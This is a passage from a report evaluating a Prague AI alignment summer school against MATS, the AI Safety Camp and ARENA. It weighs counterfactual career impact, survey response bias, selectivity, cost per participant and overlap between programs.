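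Many participants were interested in alignment before they applied. The school advertises on forums where people discuss the subject, and someone willing to spend four days of July on it may well have been heading for the field already. An estimate of the school's effect therefore has to account for what participants would have done without it.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* uses application forms as a baseline for 342 participants in an introductory course. From the forms, BlueDot estimated that 18 of them (5%) were working on AI safety when it accepted them. It later searched for each person online and sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 (37%) were now working on AI safety more or less full-time. Subtracting those already in the field leaves a large increase of 105, but some of these people would have joined without the course, especially as the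 field was growing quickly.

A fairer test would compare participants with similar people who did not attend. The Prague school turns away qualified late applicants once it is full, and they may serve as that comparison group. The organisers could look up both groups three years later. The comparison would still favour the school slightly, since people who apply early may be keener or better connected.

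Comparing participants with qualified late applicants would also detect only a large effect. If there were 120 participants and 40 such applicants, and about 30% of such people normally ended up in alignment, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/120 + 1/40)), or about 8 percentage points. Participants would have to be ahead by about 16 points for the difference to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. A four-day course is unlikely to change that many careers, so the organisers would probably have to combine data from several editions.

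A program's effect is also harder to judge when people take several. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes Chris Leong, who had completed ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school. Leong had also led an AI Safety Camp project on AI systems that give wise advice, and continued that research at ERA. Each of these programs could reasonably list Leong among its alumni, but it would be hard to separate their contributions from one another or from Leong's extensive experience as an organiser, which included work on AI safety groups in Australia and New Zealand.

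The same question applies to a whole organisation, Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. He argues persuasively that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the fellowship let them watch one another work before committing to anything. But an Apollo researcher has said much the same of the AI Safety Camp, saying that it brought them into the field and that no other program could have replaced it. Both accounts may be true, because Apollo may have needed both programs. Adding up the credit given to each program would then count Apollo twice.

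### MATS

MATS publishes much more about its alumni than the Prague school does. Its fellows work on a research project for 12 weeks. Each has an experienced researcher as a mentor and a research manager who helps plan the work and deal with obstacles. Fellows receive $1,250 a week, meals, and either housing or money for it. They can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS reports that more than 80% get it.

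For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18. It first used a language model to screen out those who clearly fell short, then used language models to grade the rest. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

In its grading formula for experimental research, MATS gave research skill 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the technical mark was for machine learning engineering, and the rest was split between software engineering and mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the work they were applying to do. A physicist with perfect marks but no relevant research could therefore reach only 80% of the maximum. Four days of lectures in Prague would do little to raise that score.

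The best-known figures on MATS's results come from its own staff. In a recruitment notice for summer 2026, Dhan, who works on MATS's operations, wrote that the programme had supported more than 450 researchers, and that of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working directly on AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. Later in 2026, the MATS website reported 631 participants since late 2021, more than 220 research publications, and 75% of alumni working in alignment, transparency or security.

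The fall from 80% to 75% does not necessarily mean that MATS has become less effective, because the newer figure covers all alumni, including recent graduates who may still be studying or looking for work. MATS does not say, for either figure, how many alumni's jobs it could not establish or how many alumni were already in the field when they joined. The second omission matters a good deal because MATS gives applicants extra marks for relevant research experience.

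MATS's surveys are also incomplete. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), posted under the forum username utilistrutil, is based on answers from 46% of the alumni of the first four programs. If, for example, 80% of those who answered worked in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on what the others were doing. MATS can narrow that range by looking up the people who didn't answer.

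A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, who MATS warned were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni. Asked how the fellowship had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Publications took time to appear. At least 70% of respondents from the fourth and fifth cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 40% or less from the two parts of the eighth. Each group had only 4 to 18 people, but the pattern is a reason not to expect much visible work yet from people who attended the Prague school in 2025 or 2026.

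A few alumni have described what they would have done otherwise, which is rarer and more useful than praise. Thomas Larsen, now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, had been teaching himself a branch of mathematical alignment theory because he liked the mathematics. He estimated that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have without it. This is one person's guess, and MATS chose to publish it, but it compares the program with a specific alternative.

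### The AI Safety Camp and ARENA

The AI Safety Camp met in Prague for ten days in October 2018. By its ninth edition, in 2024, it was an online program in which people worked in teams for about three months alongside a degree or a job. Research leads proposed the projects and interviewed applicants for their teams. The organisers preferred this to competing with other programs for well-known mentors, and hoped that some of the leads would become well known themselves.

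The AI Safety Camp's first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams. The ninth had about 150 participants and received 222 applications to join teams. If about 120 of the 150 were team members and the rest were leads, the camp accepted more than half of these applicants, a far larger share than MATS accepts.

The AI Safety Camp was also short of money. Its organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers and published two main budgets for the tenth. The smaller, $58,000, covered pay for two people for four months, with no stipends for participants and no support for teams once they had started. The larger, $313,000, included stipends for about 160 people. The tenth edition ran on the smaller budget.

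The AI Safety Camp's evidence of success consists mostly of testimonials and a list of alumni's jobs. Its organisers also reported that it ranked first for average usefulness in a survey by Daniel Filan, who had taught at the first Prague school. They have been unusually frank about the limits of such evidence, and publicly asked former participants to send in bad experiences as well as good ones. They counted jobs at OpenAI among the camp's results, but later added that they considered such jobs harmful on balance. Reporting only the percentage of alumni "working in AI safety" obscures disagreements like this, because it counts a safety job at a leading AI company as a success by everyone's standards.

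ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming and machine learning skills that people need to run alignment experiments. This report has no comparable figures on ARENA's size, selectivity or results, so it compares only what the programmes teach. Someone could leave the Prague school with a good idea of why an experiment matters and still be unable to run it. ARENA's training addresses that problem, and it matches the engineering part of the MATS score much more closely than the school's teaching does.

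The other three programs differ widely in scale and cost:

| Program | Length | Size | Share of applicants accepted | Cost or support per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school | 4 days | 120 planned (2025) | Unknown | $958 grant per planned place |
| MATS | 12 weeks | About 120 offers (summer 2026) | About 5% | $27,000 in stipend and computing, plus housing |
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months, part-time | About 150 (2024) | Probably over half | About $360–$1,960, as budgeted for 160 people |

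The last column measures different things in different rows. The school's figure is a grant rather than the full cost, and the MATS figure leaves out staff, offices and meals. The lower figure for the camp assumes that the cheaper version would have had as many participants as the full one.

Still, the gap between the school and MATS is too large for these details to explain. The Long-Term Future Fund could have supported about 28 planned places in Prague with the $27,000 that one MATS fellow received in stipend and computing in summer 2026. The school could be good value even if it helped each participant very little. If one participant in 28 gained as much as a typical MATS fellow and the others gained nothing, the two programmes would be about equally good uses of that money, but nobody knows whether the school does better or worse than that.

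### Does the school compete with these programs?

The school probably takes very few participants away from longer programs. It lasts four days, about a fifteenth of the working time in a MATS fellowship, and few people would turn down a paid research position to attend lectures. The dates can clash, since the summer 2026 fellowship ran from June to August and the school was in mid-July. But a MATS fellow already has a mentor and a project, so needs an overview less.

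The school and the camp are more likely to compete for money. The camp's organisers sought support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also paid for work at ACS, and from the school's funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund has since announced that it is closing. EA Funds is replacing it with a fund for work on transformative AI that will also support field-building, so the school and the camp may again apply to the same funder.

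The argument for the school as a feeder is that it helps prepare people to apply elsewhere. MATS applicants choose a research area and later a particular mentor, and someone who has spent four days listening to and questioning researchers with different approaches should be better at choosing. Attending might also save a person like Larsen some months of studying a subject mainly because it is enjoyable. The lectures are a weaker reason to attend, because the organisers have put recordings of past editions online. Participants have to go to Prague for the conversation and the contacts, though MATS alumni named connections less often than skills or a stronger CV.

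Some of the contacts could lead directly to MATS. Kulveit is listed as a MATS mentor, so a participant who liked his lectures in Prague could apply to work with him through MATS, though it is unclear which cohorts he has mentored. Evan Hubinger, who was due to speak at the 2025 school by video, mentored Hobbhahn and three others among the 13 former fellows whose testimonies appear on the MATS website. Kulveit has also advised the World Health Organization and the Czech government, among others, which gives participants interested in policy at least one person to ask.

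The school and MATS share some senior people, but there is no documented case of a participant going from one to the other. The best evidence of movement between the school and any of these programs is an organiser's 2018 report of overlap with the camp. People do combine such programs. Leong, for example, went through a different summer school, ARENA, the camp and a fellowship. Some people have probably used the Prague school in the same way, since it has had several hundred planned places since 2022.
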